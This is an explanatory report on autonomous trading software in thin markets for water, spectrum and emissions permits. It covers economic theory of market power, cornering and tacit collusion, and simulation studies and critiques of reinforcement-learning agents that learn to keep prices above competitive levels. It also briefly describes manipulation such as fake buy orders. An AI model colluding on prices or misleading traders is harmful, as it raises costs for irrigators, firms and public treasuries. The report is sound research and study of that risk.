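# Autonomous trading agents in small markets for water, spectrum and emissions permits

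## Small markets for water, spectrum and emissions permits, and the software that can trade in them

Governments limit the use of some shared resources by capping the total and dividing it into rights that people can trade. Emissions trading schemes and the water markets of south-eastern Australia work this way, and auctions of radio spectrum work in much the same way. Many of these markets have so few traders that one, or several acting alike, can move the price. Software already trades shares, currencies and commodities without a person approving each order, and it could do the same with water or permits. But programs built to earn as much as possible might keep prices away from the competitive level without being instructed to, and they might find profitable ways to mislead other traders.

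### From a cap to a tradable right

The government first caps the total amount of the resource that users may take in a given period. It then issues rights that add up to this cap, either free to existing users or by auction, and holders may sell them. A factory that can cut its emissions for €30 a tonne gains by doing so and selling its spare permits at €70 to a factory whose own cuts would cost €100. The cuts therefore happen where they are cheapest, regardless of who first received the permits. Finally, an authority measures what each holder uses and penalises anyone who exceeds their rights, because otherwise nobody would need to buy them.

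The European Union runs a large scheme of this kind for greenhouse gases. Each permit, also called an allowance, covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The *Final report on the EU carbon market* (2022), by the EU's financial markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes how allowances are issued, traded and used. The European Commission creates them in an electronic registry. Some go free to industrial operators, and member states auction the rest. In these uniform-price auctions, the platform ranks bids from the highest price down and adds up their quantities until they cover the volume on sale. Every winner pays the price of the last bid needed to reach that volume. Allowances then change hands until a yearly deadline, when each operator must surrender enough of them to cover its emissions. That deadline has moved from April to September,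 according to ESMA's *Carbon Markets Report 2025* (2025).

A statutory plan limits how much water users may take from the Murray–Darling Basin, the river system that waters much of Australia's farmland. An irrigator holds a lasting right, called an entitlement. During the season, the state credits the entitlement with a volume of water, called a water allocation, that depends on how much the dams hold. The irrigator can use the allocation on a crop or sell it for the season while keeping the entitlement. Trade began as informal deals between neighbouring farmers. By the time of the *Murray–Darling Basin water markets inquiry* (2021) by the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, it was worth more than A$1.8 billion in an average year.

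The cap on radio spectrum is partly physical, since two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. A regulator sets aside a band of frequencies, divides it into blocks and auctions licences, each giving one operator exclusive use of a block in a region for many years. Enforcement means policing transmissions outside the licensed band, area and power level. Operators can often resell licences, usually with the regulator's consent, but most competition for them takes place in the auction.

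### What makes a market thin

A thin market is one with so few traders or trades that one participant's orders noticeably change the price. Some markets are thin because few firms have any use for the right being traded. A nationwide mobile licence, for example, is of little value to a company without a network, and in many countries only three or four companies have a network.

Geography can also split a large market into smaller ones. Water has to flow down a particular river to reach its buyer, and channels have limited capacity, so Australian authorities restrict trade between some river zones. When trade opens, a limited volume can move from one zone to another, and once traders have taken it, the zones separate again. A basin with A$1.8 billion of yearly trade may therefore consist of several small markets with different prices at a given time.

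Timing also matters because a trader who misses the right moment cannot make up for it the following week. Irrigators need water when their crops do, permit holders care most about price as the surrender deadline approaches, and a spectrum band may come up for sale once in a decade or two.

The fixed supply underlies all this. In an ordinary market, a high price attracts new producers, who bring it down. A cap is designed to prevent new supply, so if a large holder keeps permits off the market, newcomers can't make more and the remaining sellers can offer only what they already have.

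Traders in a thin market can influence the price, but they may not do so, or may gain little if they do. In *Market power in California's water market*, Tomori, Ansink and colleagues (2024) estimated how far traders in the state's surface water market could profit by moving the price. They found limited market power, although they called the market thin. Their result depends on a model in which each trader chooses a quantity taking everyone else's as given. This assumption excludes collusion, so the result offers little reassurance about traders who learn to respond to one another. The ACCC likewise found no evidence that investors had manipulated prices or exercised market power to raise them in the southern, connected part of the Murray–Darling Basin. In 2021, it also found very few rules on traders' conduct and no specific agency overseeing trade.

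The EU's carbon permit market is large, but few firms bid in its auctions. Traders exchanged 13.8 billion tonnes' worth of allowances in 2025, mostly through futures and options, for a total of €777 billion, according to ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026). This volume was about thirteen times the emissions the scheme covered that year. The scheme covers more than 10,000 installations, but only 47 firms bid in the 2025 auctions, and ten of them bought almost 90% of the 589 million allowances sold. In 2024, three buyers took an average of 60% of each auction.

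The auctions are probably harder to rig than these figures suggest. Many of the bidders buy on behalf of companies that need allowances, and the largest bidders resell in the wider market. If they held the auction price down, any other admitted bidder could outbid them and sell at the higher exchange price the same day. Small permit schemes with little resale lack this check, as do spectrum auctions.

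### Three kinds of trading agent

A trading agent is software that chooses and places bids, offers or applications without a person approving each one. This excludes programs that draft orders but wait for their owner's approval to place them.

The simplest kind, the scripted agent, follows fixed instructions and does not learn. "Buy 50 megalitres if the price falls below A$200" is a complete script. The script's author decided how the agent behaves, and an investigator with access to the code can read those instructions.

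A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn most. Its programmer supplies a set of possible prices, a measure of profit and a rule for updating. The agent posts a price, records the profit that follows and adjusts its estimate of what that price is worth. It usually chooses the prices with the highest estimates, but occasionally tries others in case conditions have changed. Nobody tells it how to treat competitors, but if rivals have tended to answer its price cuts with their own, its estimate of what a price cut earns will fall.

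A language-model agent makes decisions by prompting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The surrounding program sends the model market data and the owner's plain-language instructions, then turns the reply into an order. The agent needs no practice in the market it enters, because the model was trained on a great deal of writing about prices and bargaining. Its owner usually rents the model from one of a few companies, so competing traders in a thin market may be relying on the same model.

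Working systems often mix these designs. For example, a model trained on past data may forecast prices, while a fixed script determines how the system acts on those forecasts.

### Collusion, manipulation and the competitive benchmark

Judging whether traders have distorted a price requires a competitive benchmark. This is the price or profit to expect if each trader did the best it could for itself in a single round, ignoring later rounds. In a thin market, the benchmark differs from the textbook price for a market with countless traders, because it allows for the fact that a seller who holds a third of the water has reason to keep some back even when acting alone. A high price is therefore weak evidence of collusion until someone has worked out what the price would have been without it.

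Collusion moves the price away from the benchmark in the colluders' favour. In explicit collusion, traders communicate or agree, for example by meeting, sending messages or dividing up customers. Tacit collusion reaches the same outcome without an agreement, because each trader expects rivals to retaliate if it competes harder. A seller doesn't undercut the others today if it would lose more in a price war tomorrow than it would gain now. In a learning program, this expectation can be just a stored estimate that undercutting leads to low profits.

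Sellers of water or permits who collude raise the price that irrigators and factories pay, while bidders who collude in a public auction lower the price and reduce public revenue. Suppose two mobile operators want one licence, in an auction where the price rises until one of them drops out. The licence is worth €80 million to the first and €75 million to the second, and the seller's minimum price is €20 million. If they compete, the second drops out at €75 million and the first pays about that much. If the second stays away, expecting the first to return the favour at the next sale, the first pays €20 million and the treasury loses about €55 million. This kind of harm is easy to overlook because nobody outside the auction sees a price rise.

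Manipulation means trading to create a false or artificial price, or to mislead other traders. One trader can do it alone. In one typical method, the trader posts large buy orders without intending to complete them, so that others think demand is strong and bid up the price, then sells to them at the higher price and cancels the orders. Openly withholding water in the hope of a better price uses market power but involves no deception.

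### Who uses such software in 2025 and 2026

Professional trading desks routinely use scripted agents, while learning software mostly plays a supporting part. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry-led body, draws on discussions with practitioners among its members. The most common use they described is a module that forecasts prices or measures market conditions and passes the result to a conventional program that handles the orders. Separate controls, such as limits on price and order size, stand between the AI and the market. As far as the board understands, firms do not use generative AI to trade directly, and AI systems do not yet deal with one another autonomously. Firms have an interest in describing themselves as well supervised, but the Dutch financial regulator reached a similar view in AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). It concluded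 that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread, though firms may use self-learning algorithms to find trading signals and carry out orders.

Counting the firms that use learning software is harder. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reported a survey from the third quarter of 2025 in which 728 firms listed 836 uses of AI, in operation or development. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, and 5% of all uses had a high degree of autonomy. Yet in February 2026 ESMA (2026) referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading, and the AFM cites its own 2023 study as evidence that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading.

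The make-up of the survey probably explains much of the gap. A third of the respondents had ten or fewer staff, and 319 came from Portugal and Malta, compared with eight from the Netherlands, home to some of Europe's largest algorithmic trading firms. The survey covers ordinary investment firms reasonably well but is poor evidence about the specialists most likely to bring a learning agent into the carbon market. The evidence on reinforcement learning in particular is older. ESMA economist Bagattini (2024) described self-updating models of this type as "still rare in practice" in conference slides from June 2024.

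Language-model agents have spread fastest in the accounts of private investors. Chmiel (2026) reported in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* that at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected them to live accounts between January and June 2026. Nine of the ten named Anthropic's Claude as a model customers could use. The products differ in how far the model can trade on its own, which is what makes something a trading agent. Interactive Brokers requires the client to approve every order the model drafts, while Robinhood opened separate accounts for more hands-off trading.

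In late September, Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, with approval of each trade optional, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts through an earlier, more technical version. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that professionals expect slower change in their own work, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

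The retail figures show that connecting a language model to a live market is now easy. They provide little evidence about thin markets, because a private investor's order for a widely traded share hardly moves its price. Some of the markets in this report are also harder to enter. EU allowance auctions admit only certain categories of firm, and each firm must hold a registry account and appoint at least one representative to bid.

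As of December 2026, there is no documented case of a reinforcement-learning agent or a language-model agent trading water allocations, bidding for spectrum or trading emissions permits. The closest example is in the EU carbon market, where ESMA observed high-frequency firms and market makers trading by algorithm in 2022, often from Britain and the United States, and holding only small net positions. ESMA called the share of such trading "significant" but did not distinguish scripted software from software that learns. Machine learning is common among these kinds of firms, so some probably already use it in carbon trading, at least to produce forecasts that a script then uses.

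In water markets, the documented automation is software that submits trade applications in the Murray–Darling Basin, and there is no sign that it learns. Evidence is scarcest for spectrum. An operator committing hundreds of millions in a sale that may not recur for a decade has good reason to have people decide each bid, though it may well use software to advise them.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such agents exist, because trade records normally identify an account or a firm and seldom the program that chose the order. In the Murray–Darling Basin, even the identification of accounts and firms was incomplete in 2021, when the ACCC recommended that traders provide identifiers when lodging a trade for approval.

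## What economic theory predicts when few traders share a fixed supply

A trader who can move the price may profit from doing so, whether a person or a program places the orders. Economists worked out most of the ways to do this decades ago, with human traders in mind. A single large holder can use some of them alone, but collusion needs several traders who meet repeatedly in the market.

### One large permit holder

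Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, set out the standard model of a permit market with one dominant firm. The dominant firm sets the price. The other firms take that price as given and buy permits until another permit would cost as much as cutting another unit of emissions. The market lasts for one period, and every trade is at the same price. The full derivation is in Hahn's doctoral thesis, *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (1981).

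Suppose a large firm emits 100 units of a pollutant and a group of small firms together emits another 100. The government caps the total at 100, so the two sides must together cut 100 units. On each side, the tenth unit costs €10 to cut, the fortieth €40 and so on, so cutting q units costs q²/2 in total. The cheapest plan is for each side to cut 50 units, which costs €1,250 a side, or €2,500 in all. A permit then sells for €50, the cost of the last unit cut.

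Now suppose the government gives 80 permits to the large firm and 20 to the small ones. Without trade, the total cost would be €3,400. If the large firm sells x permits, the small firms have to cut only 80 − x units, so the price is 80 − x. Each extra sale lowers the price of every permit the large firm sells, which reduces its marginal revenue to 80 − 2x. The sale also forces the large firm to cut another unit, at a cost of 20 + x. The firm does best when its marginal revenue equals this cost, at x = 20.

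The large firm therefore sells 20 permits instead of the efficient 30 and cuts only 40 units. The small firms cut 60, the price rises to €60, and the total cost rises to €2,600. Compared with the efficient outcome, the large firm gains €150 and the small firms lose €250, so €100 is wasted. Trade still saves €800 of a possible €900.

The same calculation for other allocations gives:

| Permits given to the large firm | What it does | Price | Total cost |
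|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys 33 | €33 | €2,778 |
| 20 | buys 20 | €40 | €2,600 |
| 50 | does not trade | €50 | €2,500 |
| 80 | sells 20 | €60 | €2,600 |
| 100 | sells 33 | €67 | €2,778 |

The distortion disappears when the large firm receives 50 permits, because it then has nothing to buy or sell and no reason to influence the price. Hahn proved more generally that total cost is lowest only when the dominant firm receives exactly the number of permits it will use, and rises as the allocation moves away from that number in either direction. In this model, a firm's power over the price therefore depends on how much it needs to trade, regardless of how much it pollutes.

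With 80 permits, the competitive benchmark is €60, because the large firm raises the price to that level on its own. An investigator who used €50 as the benchmark would mistake one firm's market power for collusion.

A government could in principle remove the problem by choosing the right allocation, but it would need detailed knowledge of each side's costs, as Carlén (2002) points out in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets*. Auctioning the permits doesn't necessarily help either. Montero (2009) shows in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* that a large firm can do better by staying out of a uniform-price auction and buying from the small firms afterwards. In the example, the large firm would then be in the table's first row, paying €33 a permit instead of €50.

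The model is less useful when every trader is large, which is common in thin markets. Hahn extended it to two dominant firms and found clear results only in special cases, such as when both are sellers or both are buyers. Montero tested a similar model on two large firms with almost no small firms. It predicted that the two would hardly trade and would incur twice the cost they would by bargaining with each other. A rival model, in which all the firms submit supply and demand schedules, predicts the efficient price however the permits are allocated. Montero finds neither model satisfactory, and theory gives little guidance on what three or four large traders will do.

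How much a large trader distorts the market also depends on the trading rules. In Hahn's model, a large firm sells less because each extra sale lowers the price of all its permits. In a double auction, it can sell some permits at a high price and others later for less, so it has less reason to hold back. Carlén cites laboratory experiments in which double auctions stayed close to efficient even with a single dominant trader. Water is also traded one deal at a time and at different prices, so Hahn's result may overstate the distortion in water markets.

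### Cornering the market before a deadline

In Hahn's model, firms that find permits too expensive can cut their emissions instead. They lose that option when a trader corners the market by buying up rights before a compliance deadline, and they must then pay whatever the trader asks. This can work in permit markets because firms often surrender permits after they have emitted, when it is too late to cut those emissions.

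Suppose both sides in the example have cut 50 units, expecting a price of €50. As the deadline approaches, the large firm has 60 permits and the small firms have 40, but each side needs 50. If the penalty is €200 per missing permit, the large firm can charge almost that much for each of its ten spare permits. It collects nearly €1,500 more than it would at €50, ten times its gain from ordinary withholding.

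The penalty for missing permits caps their price only if paying it cancels the obligation to surrender them. If the regulator also deducts the missing permits from the next year's allocation, a desperate buyer would pay up to the penalty plus the value of a permit next year. Cornering the market doesn't raise the cost of cutting emissions in the first year, because both sides have already made the efficient cuts. It causes waste in later years, when firms that fear another squeeze hoard permits or cut emissions more than they need to.

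Cornering is also risky. Heavy buying pushes up the price, and sellers who guess the plan will wait for a better offer. Permits left over after the deadline are worthless if they expire, or worth only the next year's price if they don't. Other firms with stored permits can break the corner by selling them. In a water market, a trader who took all the volume available when trade into a dry river zone opened would have similar power over irrigators there until the next opening.

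When permits keep their value from year to year, a large seller gains because it can sell slowly, but a large buyer is weakened. Montero describes a model he built with the economist Matti Liski, in which a large firm and a group of small ones have identical costs and share a stock of storable permits. If the large firm starts with the whole stock, the initial price is 55% above the efficient level and total costs are 28% higher. If it starts with none and must buy, it lowers the initial price by only about 4%, because the small firms know it will need to buy more later and hold on to their permits.

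### Raising rivals' costs

A firm may also want permit prices to be high because its competitors have to buy permits. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, added a second market to Hahn's model, in which the large firm and the small ones sell the same product, such as electricity. The large firm holds more permits than it otherwise would, which raises the permit price and the small firms' costs. They produce less, the price of electricity rises, and the large firm earns more on what it sells. According to Carlén, the effect is stronger when the firm can easily move the permit price, its rivals' output depends heavily on that price, and customers and rivals respond little to a higher product price.

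Suppose every permit the large firm keeps is worth an extra €15 to it in the electricity market. With 80 permits, it now sells only 15, and the price reaches €65. With 50 permits, the allocation that previously removed the distortion, it buys five more and raises the price to €55. A large firm that needs to buy many permits wants them to be cheap for itself but expensive for its rivals. The second motive can partly offset the first and reduce the distortion.

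The evidence that firms would do this is mixed. Early laboratory experiments seemed to confirm the theory, but participants had to settle their permit holdings before they could sell any product. Carlén ran a version closer to real carbon trading, with double auctions in both markets and permits due only at the end. The dominant firm withheld some electricity, yet in later periods prices, permit holdings and total output came close to competitive levels. Montero also doubts that the strategy can be recognised from permit trades. In his numerical example, other effects completely offset its effect on trades, though he notes that this depends partly on the numbers he chose. He adds that the manipulation some economists suspect in California's nitrogen oxide permit market in 2000 and 2001 involved a different mechanism.

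A trader gains from buying up supply to hurt a rival only if the two also compete to sell what they produce. Mobile operators do, and a company that buys spectrum it hardly needs can leave a competitor with a slower network. Irrigators mostly don't, since a farmer who sells almonds on a world market gains nothing when a neighbour pays more for water.

### When tacit collusion can last

Tacit collusion depends on traders expecting retaliation if they cheat. According to *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), the retaliation must cost the cheat more than the cheating earned, and the other traders must find it worthwhile to carry out. A return to ordinary competition meets the second condition, because each trader is then doing the best it can for itself.

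Let C be a trader's profit in each round of collusion, D its profit in the round when it cheats, and N its profit in each round at the competitive benchmark. Let w be the weight it puts on profit one round later, so that w = 0.9 means €1 in the next round counts as 90 cents now. Economists call this weight the discount factor. A trader who goes on colluding earns

C + wC + w²C + … = C/(1 − w).

A trader who cheats earns D once and N ever after, which is worth D + wN/(1 − w). Colluding is at least as good if

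C/(1 − w) ≥ D + wN/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating. The denominator is the cheat's profit in the round when it cheats minus its profit in each later round.

In a simple example, two irrigators in the same river zone have plenty of spare water, and the price per megalitre is A$120 minus A$1 for every megalitre they sell between them. If each maximises its own earnings, each sells 40 megalitres at A$40 and earns A$1,600. If they restrict sales to 30 each, the price is A$60 and each earns A$1,800. If one cheats while the other still sells 30, the cheat's best choice is to sell 45, which lowers the price to A$45 and earns it A$2,025. Cheating gains A$225 once, but costs A$200 in every later round if both go back to selling 40. Collusion can last if w, the value each places on a dollar earned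 next round relative to a dollar now, is at least 225/425, or about 0.53.

For n equal firms in a linear market of this kind, where each chooses a quantity, the threshold works out at

(n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

The threshold is 0.53 for two firms, 0.57 for three and 0.75 for ten. More firms make collusion harder because each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and gains more by cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a different threshold, 1 − 1/n, for firms that set prices and sell identical goods, which gives 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. A firm that cuts its price in that market takes every customer at once, so cheating is more tempting in a large group.

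Collusion is easier to sustain when traders meet often. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a trader in a weekly market should weight profit in the next round at about 0.999 of profit now. For two operators who meet only at a spectrum auction every ten years, the weight is 0.61. At an interest rate of 10% it falls to 0.39, which is too low for two firms to collude under either formula. Operators that compete for several bands, or bid over many rounds in one auction, have more chances to retaliate.

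At a weight of 0.999, the quantity formula would allow almost 4,000 equal firms to collude, which is hardly plausible. So in markets that trade frequently, impatience is seldom the main obstacle to collusion. Traders also have to reach a shared understanding without discussing it, and then notice when someone breaks it. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that theory can identify collusive outcomes that would last if traders reached them, but gives little indication of whether they will. Theory therefore leaves open whether learning programs reach such an outcome through trial and error.

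A fixed supply helps colluders by keeping out newcomers, but it can also leave traders without the means to cheat or retaliate. If each irrigator in the example had only 30 megalitres, both would sell everything and the price would be A$60 without any collusion. The formula also assumes that each round brings fresh supply, but an irrigator who sells water this week can't sell it again next week. For stored permits, Montero argues that sellers can sustain a monopoly price only if they can still collude after the stock has run out. If they have nothing to gain from colluding at that stage, the threat of ending the collusion won't deter cheating.

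### Trigger strategies in a noisy market

The discussion so far has assumed that each trader knows at once when another cheats. Often a trader sees only the market price, and a low price may mean that a rival secretly sold more or that demand was weak. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel could still deter cheating. Its members sell the restricted quantity as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger level. If the price falls below that level, for whatever reason, they all return to competitive quantities for a set number of rounds and then start colluding again.

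This rule leads to price wars even when nobody cheats, because weak demand sometimes sets one off. The firms may be fairly sure that demand was the cause, but they still have to go through with the price war, because excusing low prices would make cheating safe.

Suppose demand is now uncertain but the two irrigators' average profits are as before. In any round of collusion, the price has a 10% chance of falling below the trigger if both keep to the restricted quantity, and a 40% chance if one cheats. Cheating gains an irrigator A$225 and makes a price war 30 percentage points more likely, so the war must cost each irrigator at least A$750 to deter it. If they care almost as much about later rounds as about the present one, the war must last six rounds. They then collude for an average of ten rounds before each war, and each earns an average of A$1,725 a round instead of A$1,800. A lower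 trigger would set off fewer wars when nobody has cheated, but it would also detect cheating less often.

A price collapse in a thin market doesn't prove that collusion has ended, because the collapse may help sustain it. Publishing better information can help colluders by letting them tell cheating from bad luck. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied the opposite case, in which rivals' quantities are public and their prices private. A public register that lists who sold how much water or how many permits, but not at what price, would create those conditions.

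### A thin market with limited market power

Evidence from California's surface water market weighs against these models. Tomori and colleagues studied short-term water leases from 1993 to 2015. The traders are mostly water districts, public bodies that supply farms or households, and they negotiate in pairs. Matching the leases to records of each district's water produced 1,131 observations covering 161 districts. On average, each district appeared as a seller fewer than four times in 23 years.

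In their model, buyers have the market power, and each decides how much to buy from each seller while taking the other buyers' purchases as given. The more water a seller sells, the more it values what remains, so buying more raises the price. Knowing this, each buyer buys less than it would at a fixed price. The markdown is the gap between what the last unit is worth to the buyer and the price the buyer pays. It equals the volume bought multiplied by the rate at which the seller's price rises per extra unit.

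To estimate that rate, Tomori and colleagues used changes in water allocations caused by rain and snowfall, which districts cannot influence. They found that the price rises by 58 cents per acre-foot (about 1,233 cubic metres) for every thousand acre-feet sold. This implies an average markdown of $4.60 per acre-foot, or about 6% of the price. The markdown was larger in a small group of low-priced, high-volume deals, many of which moved water from farms to environmental use. A model with a different demand curve gave an average of $6.97. The effect was smaller when the model assigned market power to sellers instead of buyers.

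The main reason is close to Hahn's point about net trade. Districts already hold most of the water they use, and a buyer rarely takes a large share of any seller's supply. A seller who dislikes an offer can use the water itself. It can also look for another buyer, because canals and reservoirs connect nearly every pair of districts. Tomori and colleagues call the market "thin" in trades but "thick" in possibilities to trade.

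In one less reassuring check, they let the data determine how strongly buyers' market power affects prices, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 is the most their model allows. The estimate was 5.7. They took this as support for attributing the market power to buyers, but warned that the sample is too small for much precision. Taken literally, the estimate would make the markdown more than five times as large. Coordinated buying would push the estimate above 1, but so would a model that fits the market badly.

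The 6% figure therefore applies best to markets where most users already hold the rights they need and have many possible trading partners. Users in a Murray–Darling zone closed to trade lack that choice of partners, and firms short of permits at a surrender deadline can't meet their needs from their own holdings. In a spectrum auction, bidders start without the licences on sale and may have no other seller to buy from.

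## Reinforcement-learning agents in simulated pricing games

Economists have mostly used simulations to study whether learning agents arrive at collusive prices. The agents set prices against each other for many rounds, and economists compare the result with the competitive benchmark. Most of the current debate stems from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which found that simple agents settled on prices well above the benchmark without communicating. Researchers have since reproduced the high prices many times, but they disagree about the cause.

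### How Q-learning works

The agents in that experiment used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps its estimates in a table. Each row is a state (what the agent can observe before it acts), and each column is an action, here a price. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total profit from charging that price in that state and then choosing the price with the highest Q-value in every later round. The discount factor w from the previous section gives later profits less weight.

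A version with only two prices, which den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, analysed, makes the table small enough to follow. Two sellers, each with a cost of €1 per unit, can charge either €1.47, the competitive price, or €1.93, the price a monopolist owning both firms would choose. With 1,000 potential customers, the demand model gives an agent these profits per round:

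| | Rival charges €1.93 | Rival charges €1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges €1.93 | €337 | €118 |
| Agent charges €1.47 | €368 | €223 |

In any single round, a seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does, but both sellers earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. The state is the pair of prices from the previous round. There are four such pairs and two prices to choose from, so the table has eight entries.

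After each round, the agent updates only the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + w × best estimate in the new state)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest round counts. Suppose α is 0.15, w is 0.95 and both sellers charged €1.93 last time. For this state, the table currently holds 6,050 for undercutting and 6,000 for staying at the high price. The agent undercuts and earns €368. In the new state, where it has charged the low price and its rival the high one, the best estimate is only 5,400, because the rival has usually cut its own price next. The new estimate for undercutting is therefore

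0.85 × 6,050 + 0.15 × (368 + 0.95 × 5,400) = 5,967.

Undercutting now ranks below staying high, so the next time both sellers have charged €1.93, the agent will normally charge €1.93 again.

An agent explores by occasionally choosing a price at random, which corrects mistakes elsewhere in its table but reduces its profit. Exploration also makes learning harder for the rival, whose profits depend on what the agent does. Calvano's agents start out choosing entirely at random and explore less as time passes. In the settings the team examined most closely, the chance of a random price is still 67% after 100,000 rounds and falls to about 2% after a million. With enough exploration, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best strategy in an environment that stays the same, but not in one that includes another learner.

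### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues gave two agents a choice of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The agents sold similar but not identical products. A product with price p had an attraction A = exp((2 − p)/0.25), which fell as p rose. The first seller's share of customers was A₁/(A₁ + A₂ + 1), where the 1 stood for buying from neither. The agents were not given this formula. Each received only its own profit and the two prices from the previous round. Those two prices could form 225 pairs, or states, and each agent's table had one entry for each of the 15 prices it could choose in each state, or 3,375 entries.

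The team ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session ended once neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. This took from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how much the agents explored, and averaged 850,000 at mid-range levels of exploration.

The team measured the outcome with the profit gain index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

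The index, which measures how much of the possible gain over competitive profit sellers capture, was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the settings and about 0.85 in those studied most closely. In the two-price example, 0.85 would mean a profit of €320 a round, about 44% above the competitive €223, compared with 51% above it for a full monopoly. A high index can still mean little extra profit in a market where even a monopolist could not raise profits much.

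With three sellers the index fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56. Part of this fall came from poorer learning, because a fourth seller expands the table to more than 750,000 entries while the amount of exploration stays the same. When the team let three agents explore more, the index rose to about 0.75. Human sellers in early laboratory experiments rarely colluded in groups of three and almost never in groups of four, though some later experiments found more collusion. Of the complications the team tried, a competitor that entered and left at random hindered high prices the most, but the index fell only to somewhat below 0.60.

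To check that the high prices reflected collusion, the team tested conditions in which collusion could not be profitable. When they cut the discount factor to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the coarse price grid. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond when a rival undercuts them, also priced almost competitively.

In the best-known test, the researchers forced one agent to undercut for a single round after training, then let both follow their learned strategies. The other agent cut its price in the next round, and both prices climbed back over the following five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other agent cut its price by about 13%, regardless of the size of the undercut. In more than 95% of cases, the undercutting agent lost more in the price war than it had gained. This resembles the trigger strategies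 of the previous section, except that prices recover gradually and the initial cut does not bring the price down to the competitive level.

### Learned punishment or failed learning

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices "genuine" collusion if the prospect of retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, and "spurious" if undercutting would be profitable but the agents have failed to discover this. Critics have proposed several ways spurious collusion could arise.

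The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms, according to a summary of their work in *Learning to Charge More* (2025). In *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) review later simulations by Abada and others that found no collusion among Q-learning agents that explored enough. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices even among agents that had no memory or ignored future profits, and so had no reason to fear retaliation.

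Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, showed how two memoryless agents can keep returning to high prices together. When both charge the high price, each learns from occasional experiments that a low price earns more while the other stays high. When one switches, the other soon follows. Each agent's estimate for the low price then falls quickly because both now use it almost every round. The estimate for the high price hardly moves because they rarely try it, and it still reflects the time when both were charging it. It soon becomes the larger estimate again, and both agents return to the high price at about the same time. The researchers call this spontaneous coupling and proved that it disappears when an agent updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

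The results may also depend on the agents having identical settings. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, fixed one agent's exploration schedule and varied the other's. The agent that explored for longer earned more, because it could exploit a rival that had already settled on a strategy, and the two seldom both ended up with high profits. The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in 2026, objects more broadly that the competitors must all use the same algorithm, start at the same moment and choose the same settings and possible prices. It argues that this much coordination would probably require an explicit agreement.

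They also object that the agents learn to collude only on "timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 rounds away is worth 0.6% as much as immediate profit, and profit after 850,000 rounds is worth practically nothing. A firm that discounted the future at this rate would have no reason to pay for the training. A firm that trades every few minutes should use a factor much closer to 1, but Q-learning starts to work badly at such values, and the profit gain falls.

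In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues trace some of the spurious results to how the agents explore. They used a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Memoryless agents that explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Asker's team had instead given every price an unrealistically high starting estimate, so an agent tried each one until its profits fell short. Prices then stayed high even when collusion could not be profitable. Agents that explored at random reached high prices only when they had a memory and gave enough weight to later profits. Under those conditions, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. Poor exploration alone can't easily explain why memory and the weight given to later profits matter so much, but the result doesn't show that retaliation makes every kind of undercutting unprofitable.

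Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested that directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same 15-price market, switched off learning and repeated the forced undercut. The familiar pattern appeared, and a one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. They then forced an agent to raise its price for one round. In 960 pairs the other agent cut its price, as it would after an undercut, although the rise had brought it extra customers. Grondin and colleagues had seen the same response. Such a cut is odd for a punishment, but a trigger strategy can respond to any departure from the usual price, so the result doesn't settle whether the agents are punishing each other. The 2023 reply made this point about an earlier version of the finding, while conceding that the behaviour was puzzling.

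The recovery of prices after an undercut does not prove that the agents can restart cooperation either. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 states eventually led back to the same prices, so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance, whatever its cause. The researchers who ran the 2020 experiment found the same in 92% of sessions and took it as a sign that the agents could restart cooperation. They also noted that after a small undercut both agents cut prices further before recovering, which seemed hard to explain as a mechanical return. But a fixed table can produce almost any sequence of prices on the way back.

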